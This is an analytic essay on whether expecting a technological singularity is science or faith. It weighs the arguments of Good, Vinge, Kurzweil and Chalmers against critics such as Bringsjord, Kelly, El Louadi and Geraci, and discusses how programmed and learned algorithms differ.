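# Is the Technological Singularity Science or Belief? The Argument from the Limits of Programmed and Learned Algorithms

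## What the singularity claim says and what its critics deny

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or control. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who told his colleague Stanislaw Ulam in the 1950s that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching a singularity in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for it, in which machines design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil linked the idea to growth curves for computing and later dated the singularity to 2045.

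Some critics hold that expecting a singularity is a matter of belief. They argue that a computer does only what people programmed or trained it to do, so better engineering is no evidence that machines will surpass their makers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which singularity they are rejecting, and people use the word loosely. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the view of OpenAI's chief executive. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives talking this way had defined the term.

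### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument that follows takes him two sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it designs machines better than people do.
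3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. A better designer could therefore produce a better machine than that one.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

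The first two steps follow from the definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether anyone will build the machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he offered no calculation to support this.

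Step 4 has a larger gap. Good left it implicit that the process can repeat, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The machines keep improving for ever, but level off at about 21 per cent better than the first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't justify that certainty. At the end of the paper, he more frankly described his conclusions as mainly his own opinions. One of them was that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

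### Vinge's version and Kurzweil's

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put the break at the moment when technology produces any intelligence greater than human. He listed four ways this could happen. One is the machine Good described, a superhumanly intelligent computer. The other three are a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

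From then on, Vinge argued, the new minds would set the pace of progress. He drew an analogy with evolution. People can try things out in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them out in the world, and he expected a comparable gap between superhuman minds and people. He therefore defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition makes it primarily a limit on forecasting, although he identified its essence as superhumanity in one passage and as the intellectual runaway in another.

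Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He expected it never to come if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most engineers supposed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were right. In that case, he predicted, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Hardware did not level off on that schedule. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, Kurzweil estimated that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. One predicted sign of failure is therefore missing, but this is much weaker evidence for the singularity than a superhuman mind would be.

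In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued from trends that technological progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. When one method is exhausted, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000. A smooth doubling gives closer to fifteen thousand, but his point was the order of magnitude. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a coming period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to keep up with their machines by merging with them. Growth stays finite in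 his account, so he uses "singularity" as a metaphor, without the infinite value it has in mathematics.

The weak point here is the quantity that is supposed to be doubling. Engineers can measure computations per dollar, but the number of fundamental changes of method in a decade depends on which inventions one counts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who belongs to Good's camp, sorted these claims into separate schools and pointed out that their modest forms support one another while their strong forms contradict one another. Kurzweil's curves give a figure for the year 2099, for example, but on Vinge's strong view nobody can say anything about that year, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart. If Good's explosion happens, the curves are far too slow, since they record the pace of human designers. Decades of steady exponential growth are therefore good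 evidence for Kurzweil's claim but little evidence for or against Good's loop. Yudkowsky was also annoyed by a version in which some nerds expect something huge and unspecified to happen. Outsiders call this version a geek religion, and the label fits easily because there are no premises to examine.

### Fast progress is not yet a runaway

In conversation, people may call four different things the singularity: fast progress, superhuman ability at some tasks, recursive self-improvement, and runaway self-improvement. Each can occur without the ones after it.

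Fast progress is only a rate. The price of computing can fall 11,200-fold with people making every important design decision.

Very ordinary machines can also be superhuman at some tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have designed a pocket calculator. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that comparing AI with people is misleading because no single scale fits both. They describe AI as far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. Vinge had a related worry that speed alone might not produce greater intelligence, since a dog's mind running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight.

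Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly all the work, and cases where the process only speeds progress up by some multiple or quickly fizzles out. In that sense it has clearly begun, since AI already helps to write the code for new AI systems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, borrow a stricter distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement raises performance without changing the method, as when a program always searches for better neural-network designs in the same way. Strong self-improvement also changes the method, so that the next search goes better than the last. They judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form.

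A runaway is the special case in which each round of improvement makes the next one bigger or quicker, so that progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes versions of this hypothesis by whether the feedback loop runs through software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. It might be too weak to run away alone, but a wider loop that also improves the chips might still do so.

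### Programmed algorithms and learned models

The critics' argument concerns the sort of machine that would have to drive such a loop, and there are two sorts to consider.

A programmed algorithm is a procedure whose steps a person wrote out. For example, a programmer might write a rule that moves a message to the spam folder if it contains the words "free prize" and the sender is not in the address book. The computer will keep applying this rule unchanged, so it will miss "fr3e prize" until the programmer adds a line. Anyone who wonders why a message disappeared can read the rule and find out.

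A learned model gets its behaviour from numbers adjusted in training. A spam filter, for example, might store one such number, called a weight, for every word. To score a message, it adds up the weights of the words in it and converts the total *s* into a probability of spam with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If a message contains "prize", with weight 0.4, and "claim", with weight 0.1, and every other word in it has weight zero, the total is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. A person has labelled this message as spam, so the correct output is 1 and the filter's output is 0.38 too low. The training procedure adds a tenth of that difference to the weight of each word in the message, which raises "prize" to 0.438 and "claim" to 0.138, and then moves on to the next message.

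People chose the formula, the examples and the training objective, but nobody chose the value 0.438. The training objective is the score that training pushes a model to improve, which here is how closely the probabilities match the labels. After a hundred thousand messages, the filter may give a heavy weight to the name of a courier company that fraudsters are impersonating that month, even though its makers never thought of couriers.

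Good had learning machines in mind from the start. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he expected an instructor to teach it by positive and negative reinforcement, much like a child. A critic who discusses only hand-written rules therefore does not address his argument.

Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are learned models with billions of weights or more. Their makers begin with pretraining, in which they have the network predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text and computer code, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of what actually came next. Good prediction takes more than spelling and grammar. A network that has to continue a proof or a court judgment does better if it has learned something about how proofs and judgments work.

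The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of steps that earned high grades more likely. The grades may reflect people's preferences or come from a verifier, which is anything that can reliably check an answer, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. The model is now learning from its own attempts, but people still choose the standard of success.

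After training, the company releases the model, normally with its weights fixed. The model can still adapt to its input, which researchers call in-context learning, and a product may save notes from one conversation for the next, but neither changes the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares working with such a system to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Some developers want to change this. The startup Noeri, quoted in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen" and is working on systems that keep learning after release.

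### The critics' argument in numbered form

The oldest version of the argument concerns programmed machines. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* takes this to mean that a computer can do everything people know how to instruct it to do, and nothing else. On this account, computers keep producing feats that look like thought because people keep finding new algorithms and computers can carry out all of them, though the computer itself does nothing it did not do before.

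Lovelace's wording fits the hand-written spam rule better than the trained filter, since nobody knew how to order the filter to watch for couriers. In *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity*, Riemer and Peter (2026) give a description that fits both. They say today's systems do what people built them to do, extremely fast, and because they work by probabilities, they sometimes act in ways people forgot to prevent. A separate criticism is that belief in the singularity is a faith. *Future of AI 5* (2016) calls this faith "Singularism", attributes prophets and a day of judgement to it, and describes it as science expressing itself as religion.

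Put together, the strands make this argument:

1. A machine does only what people programmed or trained it to do.
2. A runaway needs a machine that goes beyond what people programmed or trained it to do.
3. No evidence shows such a machine.
4. So expecting a runaway is belief.

A critic who holds all of this can still accept very fast progress, superhuman skill at chess or proofs, and even the use of AI tools to help build AI. They deny that runaway self-improvement will follow, and that any of these things is evidence for it.

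Premise 1 can be read as a point of logic or as an empirical claim. On the first reading, everything a machine outputs follows from its code, weights and input, perhaps with some random numbers. This is true of every computer, and no experiment is needed to establish it. It is also true of the courier-spotting filter, so it doesn't limit how surprising or capable a machine can be. On the second reading, a machine can do only what its makers foresaw or could have done themselves. This would be a real limit, and a single clear counterexample would refute it.

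Premise 2 is about what a runaway requires, which is mostly a matter of logic. Good's machine only has to be very good at designing machines, and a company could train it for exactly that. In building a better successor, it would be doing what people trained it to do, so premise 2 is false if "going beyond" means escaping one's own code. Premise 2 is much more plausible if "going beyond" means finding designs that the makers could not have found, but premise 1 must then use the same meaning, which opens it to refutation. An argument that uses the first meaning in premise 1 and the second in premise 2 is invalid.

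The critics' argument has a better reading. A learned model may be dependable only within its training distribution, the range of examples or situations its training data came from. A machine better than any that exists is outside that range more or less by definition, and the knowledge of how to build one may be too. On this reading, "beyond" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, and the argument becomes an empirical claim about how well learned models work outside their training distribution.

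Premise 3 is entirely about evidence, so it can be true one year and false the next. Assessing it also requires tests that distinguish new ability from stored answers. Good recognised this difficulty in 1965. He wrote that a chess program that beats a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap has won a hollow victory, and he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game so that stored openings would be of little use.

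The step to the conclusion is also a matter of logic, and it is the weakest part of the critics' argument. People can form reasonable expectations about things that do not exist yet from trends and arguments. Good offered such an argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers later restated it more strictly. An absence of machines that go beyond their training would weaken Good's argument without making it a matter of faith. The critics' premises also fit together awkwardly. If premises 1 and 2 were both true as a matter of logic, a runaway would be impossible and premise 3 would be unnecessary. Critics who appeal to missing evidence are already treating the limits of trained machines as something that observation could overturn.

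## The argument that belief in the singularity is faith

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the most careful version of the charge that belief in the singularity is faith. Their chapter *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without proof or evidence. The three left open whether the singularity will happen and claimed only that the people who expect it lack adequate grounds. In an earlier abstract with the same title, Bringsjord and Bringsjord were blunter. They wrote that nobody should take the doctrine seriously unless people want to welcome it as "a religious view of the lowest order".

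### Weighty, unseen and far off

Bringsjord and colleagues begin with events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would change their beliefs and behaviour considerably on learning that it was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has observed, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. The resurrection of Jesus has all three properties, and so does the singularity, which they define as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They stress that they are not calling the singularity supernatural. They use the comparison because philosophers of religion have argued for centuries about what would justify belief in such an event.

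The paper grades justifications on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which has nine levels from "certainly false" to "certain". A proposition at the midpoint is counterbalanced, meaning that a rational person wouldn't bet on it or against it. The levels above that are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. For example, it is certain that 1 = 1, and it is evident that there is a cup in front of you when you are sober and looking at it.

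They then describe three kinds of believer:

- A rationalist wants a formally valid argument. A strong rationalist wants its premises to be certain, a moderate one wants them evident, and a weak one settles for probable.
- An empiricist wants direct perception of the being or event, perhaps with some deduction added.
- A fideist believes even though every available argument has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

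The argument proceeds by elimination. If believers in the singularity can satisfy neither the rationalist nor the empiricist, they are fideists.

Bringsjord and colleagues examine Good's argument, which has three steps: people will create human-level AI, that AI will create something more intelligent, and the result will create superintelligence. They accept that the argument is valid and attack its premises. They say the first can't be certain because its denial is logically consistent, relying on the idea that human minds may compute more than ordinary computers can. They say it isn't evident either, because observation in 2012 seemed to them to point the other way. Any sharp toddler was far better at conversation than the machines, and no program could take the mathematical description of a function, even one simple enough for a first programming course, and write the code to compute it.

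The authors doubted that the premises were even probable, because by their reckoning AI had been under way since Aristotle's logic and machines still programmed worse than a mediocre novice. They conceded that "this isn't much of an argument" and added that anyone who says machines will probably surpass human intelligence must know what the difference will be. They had found no account of it in the literature. Greater speed alone wouldn't count, they argued. Programmers have long known an algorithm for perfect chess that is hopelessly slow on real hardware, and aliens with computers fast enough to run it would win every game but wouldn't deserve to be called "ultraintelligent".

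That last demand is too strict. A chess federation can rate two players and predict which will win without a theory of what makes one better. Vinge, replying in the same collection, offered a rough specification anyway: a machine that could pass for a person in demanding conversation and run much faster than a brain. He called this weak superhumanity because he expected true superhumanity to involve much more.

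The empiricist standard has a different fault. No forecast could meet it, because nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened. Seismologists who expect a large earthquake in California have neither seen it nor deduced it from certainties, but they are not fideists. They argue from probable premises, which is weak rationalism. Vinge similarly wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for future technology usually have to write scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks.

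Everything therefore depends on whether the premises are probable, and the chapter's evidence on that is out of date. Chatbots now converse far better than toddlers and write beginner-level functions in seconds. Bringsjord and colleagues counted machines' failures against the singularity, so they have to count the successes in its favour. By a theorem of probability, if seeing a machine fail would make a hypothesis less likely, seeing it succeed must make the hypothesis more likely. The theorem doesn't determine how much more likely, and fluent conversation supports the first premise far more than the last.

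The authors could also have made a stronger case against weak rationalists. They judged an argument by its weakest step, which is generous to the believer because doubts accumulate. Suppose the first premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each of the two later steps has a 70 per cent chance given the steps before it. The conclusion then has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, chance of being true. Someone can therefore find every step probable and still not be justified in believing the conclusion.

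### Chalmers's three premises

The version of the argument that Bringsjord and colleagues attacked comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, and his own statement of it is more guarded than theirs. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

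1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again on that condition.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within a few centuries, if no defeater stops it.

Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean "within decades". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or unwillingness.

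After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but only by assuming that one can compare the intelligence of very different systems. Chalmers measures intelligence by a system's output, so he can leave aside whether the machine is conscious or really understands anything.

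Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument because intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where it did evolve, so we can infer little about the odds from our own existence. In a later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role for similar reasons. He had also been cautious about dates. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 somewhere above one-half and said he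 would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He notes that ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Software usually is, since a company that reaches human level with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or train for longer, and should soon have a more intelligent system.

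Most of this argument is true by definition. An extendible method is one that people can extend, so the only substantive claim is that AI will come from such a method. But Chalmers's main argument for premise 1 relies on simulating a brain, which is not clearly extendible, because making the simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Chalmers suggests that fast simulated brains would help people find another method that is extendible. That is plausible, but it is an extra step that could fail.

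Machine learning avoids the detour but raises the critics' empirical question about training distributions. If a model learned its skills from examples people produced, longer training on similar examples might only make it better at imitating people. Chalmers did not examine this possibility in 2010.

### What the last step requires

Premise 3 is Good's explosion. Chalmers imagines a series of systems, each of which creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.1 and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the series needs about 49 generations, because 1.1^49 is just over 100. That would take almost five centuries at a decade per generation, or about four years at a month per generation. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

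The series continues only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Otherwise, the machines' intelligence may level off, as in the halving series that stops at 21 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad later made diminishing returns one of his main objections to the hypothesis.

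Whether the thesis is true also depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose three successive systems score 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some test of intelligence, a tenfold gain each time. The same scores could be reported as logarithms, which are 2, 3 and 4. On that scale the gains fall from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, although the machines are the same. Chalmers sees the problem and asks for a measure that agrees with our intuitions about intelligence, but he doesn't supply one.

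He does show how to do without a general measure. The argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that people care about and that rise with it. If programmers write programs that program better than they do, and those programs do the same, each time by a large enough margin, programming ability explodes. Abilities that depend on it, perhaps including skill at science, rise too. This version of the claim is much easier to test because people can measure programming ability in many ways.

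Chalmers had no such measurements in 2010. His main support was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but that Turing came up with the computer while the average person would have produced nothing important. This is an anecdote, and a doubtful one, since Turing also had training, colleagues and the work of earlier logicians to build on.

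A teacher in an audience at Berkeley exposed the gap with a parallel argument, which Chalmers reported in his reply. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain limits how well anyone can teach. Designing AI may well be different, but the form of Good's argument can't establish that, because the superteacher argument has the same form.

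Chalmers admitted that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated on it. He had listed several ways the explosion could fail. People may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish. The ability that explodes may be one that people don't care much about. A defeater may also intervene, and he thought the most likely was a lack of motivation, for instance if people decided not to build AI+ or AI+ systems decided not to build successors.

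The clause about defeaters makes the conclusion more likely to be true but less informative. Chalmers counts resource shortages as defeaters, though he grants that some of these shortages could be treated as limits on the capacity itself. If chips or electricity ran out and superintelligence never arrived, his conclusion could still be true. It describes what intelligent systems could do under favourable conditions, so a forecast would also need to estimate how likely those conditions are.

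None of this means Chalmers relied on faith. He gave reasons for every premise, said which was the most doubtful, and concluded only that people should take the hypothesis very seriously. The charge of faith better fits Good's "unquestionably". Full confidence in premise 3 would have gone well beyond the evidence available in 2010, which consisted of an intuition about proportions and a story about Turing.

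### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, updated the no-evidence charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He reviewed the record sixty years after Good's paper and found "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. His paper is dated 30 November 2025, so it predates the 2026 measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

His best evidence is that people conceived the major design changes of 2023 to 2025, such as giving models more time to reason before they answer. No leading model had proposed, validated and deployed a new kind of architecture. Even where models learned by playing against themselves, people chose what the process could vary and what counted as success. He writes that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He supports this account by quoting a review by "McKenzie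 et al.", but his reference list omits the review, so readers can't easily check it.

Most of this is a fair account of who was in charge in 2025. But El Louadi sets a high bar by looking for self-improvement that is sustained, open-ended and autonomous. AI could be doing a growing share of the work for years before any system met that standard.

His two charts are weaker. One shows the error of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden break he thinks an explosion would produce. But he calculated these errors from the growth in computing power used for training, rather than plotting measured results. He used a scaling law, a formula that relates computing power to error by a smooth curve, so the line will look smooth as long as the growth in computing power does, whether or not the models have begun to improve themselves.

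The other chart plots annual research and development spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The yearly gain on the exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, which El Louadi interprets as diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. Improving from 44 to 60 per cent eliminates 29 per cent of a model's errors, while improving from 88 to 91.6 per cent eliminates 30 per cent. Returns may be diminishing, but the smaller gains on this exam can't establish that they are.

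Sixty years without an intelligence explosion don't test Good's prediction that one would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, because nobody had built such a machine by 2025. They do count against his guess that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and against anyone who expected systems like those of 2025 to take over their own development. El Louadi calls for more scepticism about a near-term catastrophe, and some increase is reasonable. But he is inconsistent about how much he has shown. He writes at one point that the charts refute the core mechanism of Good's argument, and later that data through 2025 don't rule out future acceleration. His evidence supports only the later statement.

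### Singularity thinking as a religion

Some critics care less about missing evidence than about how familiar the story sounds. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the pattern "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe four parts:

- The world divides into mind and body, or software and hardware.
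- Believers feel alienated, because biological minds learn slowly and biological bodies die.
- A glorious new world of computation will end this alienation.
- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci finds the same structure in ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. His main modern sources are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined machine intelligence spreading across the universe in a "Mind Fire". He likens the thousand-year reign of Jesus to the belief that technology will create a paradise on Earth before it replaces biological life. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) gives a similar account of the dream that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from the body.

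The parallel is close for Moravec and Kurzweil, but it doesn't extend to Chalmers's argument. His three premises include nothing about alienation, paradise or eternal life, and he discusses uploading as a separate question. Someone could accept the premises without expecting to live forever.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in Wired, Kevin Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and said that none rested on evidence. He compared believers to islanders in Micronesia who saw aircraft deliver goods during the Second World War and spent decades praying for the planes to return. Chalmers's argument doesn't need most of the assumptions Kelly listed.

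| Assumption, according to Kelly | Kelly's objection | Does Chalmers's argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate | Only the resources that go into AI grow exponentially | No |
| AI will be a general-purpose intelligence | Every mind trades some abilities against others | No, if one self-amplifying ability such as programming is enough |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Only brain-like tissue would think like a brain in real time | Only for the argument from brain simulation |
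| Intelligence can expand without limit | No other physical quantity is infinite | No, a limit far above the human level is enough |
| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Discovery needs experiments, and experiments take time | Not directly, but the objection threatens "soon after" |

The last objection is serious. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything already published, and that inventing better minds also takes data and trial and error. If each new AI has to wait for slow experiments, a series of 49 generations could take a very long time, however clever the designers are.

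Kelly called superhuman AI "a religious idea at this moment" because he thought its assumptions lacked evidence. But a belief can lack evidence without being religious, such as a hunch that the neighbours are about to move. Kelly also admitted that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of singularity was greater than zero.

Neil Lawrence, the machine-learning researcher who coined "Singularism" in *Future of AI 5*, was content for people to hold the belief, but he thought it was crowding out duller and more urgent questions about data. His example was the AI company DeepMind. Google's purchase of the company had set off prophecies about AI doom, but DeepMind's first real misstep was a lack of openness about an agreement with London's Royal Free hospital over the data of 1.6 million patients.

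Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, makes the comparison with religion without meaning it as an accusation. According to Geraci and Robinson, she thinks anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears in apocalyptic visions of AI. She has also written about avowedly atheist communities that set out to perfect human rationality and then return to religious tropes. In an interview with Brickell, *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she said that "religion" should not be a dirty word that people fear applying to their own cultures. In her view, those who dismiss the comparison miss a chance to reflect on themselves and lose what religious thinkers have worked out over thousands of years. Her claims don't depend on whether machines ever surpass people.

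James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the belief survives because it is useful. His December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, called the prophecy "a strategy for power". He argued that executives who warn about superintelligence while racing to build it make themselves look indispensable, attract enormous investment and draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance at work. He pointed to the forecast that human-level AI is five to twenty years away, a kind of promise people have made since the middle of the last century. Such a date is close enough to justify spending now and far enough off to postpone accountability. O'Sullivan granted that abstract work on superintelligence had clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later informed policy.

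### What an origin or a motive can show

Even if Geraci and O'Sullivan are both right, and belief in the singularity descends from Christian apocalypse and also helps companies raise money, the belief could still be true. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen avoided the fallacy in his contribution to *Singularity Hypotheses*. He thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the hope of uploading, but he still assessed the proposal on its merits. He rejected one version because a copy that a computer makes decades after someone's death has no continuity with the person who died. He thought another version, in which electronic parts gradually replace the body, was possible in principle.

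The origin of a belief does matter when people are relying on someone's word. If the only reason to expect superintelligence by 2030 is that the head of an AI company says so, his financial interest is a good reason to discount the prediction. O'Sullivan's argument works against belief of that kind, but not against a valid argument or a measurement that outsiders can repeat.

An explanation of why people believe something can also undermine the belief if it shows that they would believe it whether or not it was true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to explain Chalmers's views about consciousness in this way, suggesting seven motives that included faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers answered that many people shared his reasons without fitting the diagnosis, but he accepted that a deeper analysis might reveal an illusion common to many intelligent people. Geraci's history may similarly undermine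 the hope of living for ever in a computer, since *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* presents such beliefs as the result of a pervasive religious inheritance. But the proportionality thesis is a claim about rates of return, and it is hard to see how the Book of Revelation would lead anyone to it.

Sceptics can have questionable motives too. Michael Anissimov, another contributor to the 2012 collection, suspected that they started from a feeling that people are special and looked for arguments afterwards. He noted that the same feeling had once led people to think they were separate from the animals. As a refutation, this is no better than critics' claims about believers' motives.

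### Whether denial needs grounds

A person who has seen no good evidence for the singularity needs no further reason to decline to believe in it. On Chisholm's scale, the proposition may be counterbalanced. But denying that the singularity will happen requires premises that are at least probable, because that is also a claim about a distant future nobody has observed. Bringsjord and colleagues mostly respected this distinction, but they also called it "highly unlikely" that people would ever produce human-level AI. They based this largely on machines being poor at conversation and programming, which is no longer true.

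A better reason for doubt is that most feedback loops in nature slow or stop because they run out of resources, as Chalmers himself noted. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same of this one until somebody shows otherwise. But Chalmers also asked opponents to say which step of his argument fails and why. By his count, about seven of his 26 commentators rejected the singularity wholeheartedly, and only three of those seven engaged with his argument in detail.

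Multiplying the probabilities of the premises constrains people who deny the singularity as well as those who believe in it. Suppose a critic puts the chance of superintelligence within Chalmers's time frame, absent defeaters, at 1 per cent. If the three premises are equally probable, each gets about 21.5 per cent. A critic impressed by recent progress might give the first two 90 per cent each, and would then have to give the third, the proportionality thesis, about 1.2 per cent. A figure that low needs an argument about how returns to AI research behave, just as Good's "unquestionably" did.

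## Whether a programmed machine can exceed its program

A critic who proved that no machine can exceed its program could justify a figure that low without studying returns to research. People have argued about whether a machine can exceed its program since before anyone had built a computer.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In the last of her published notes on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's planned mechanical computer, Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could follow an analysis but couldn't anticipate a mathematical truth, and its purpose was to make available what people already knew.

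Her own example doesn't fit that description well. In the same note, she sets out a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many parts of mathematics. Each number depends on the earlier ones, so the engine would reuse its own results and repeat one group of operations. Lovelace worked out that 25 operation cards would be enough to compute the sequence to any length. She knew how to order the engine to produce the thousandth number without knowing its value.

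Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered two more precise versions of Lovelace's remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing doubted that people could meet this standard either, since nobody can be certain that their original work didn't grow from what they were taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the objection relied on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. That assumption is false, since someone can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

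Surprising a programmer is easy, though. A bug can do it, and so can a roll of the dice. Turing's reply refutes the claim that programmers foresee everything their programs will do, but it gives no reason to expect the surprises to be good.

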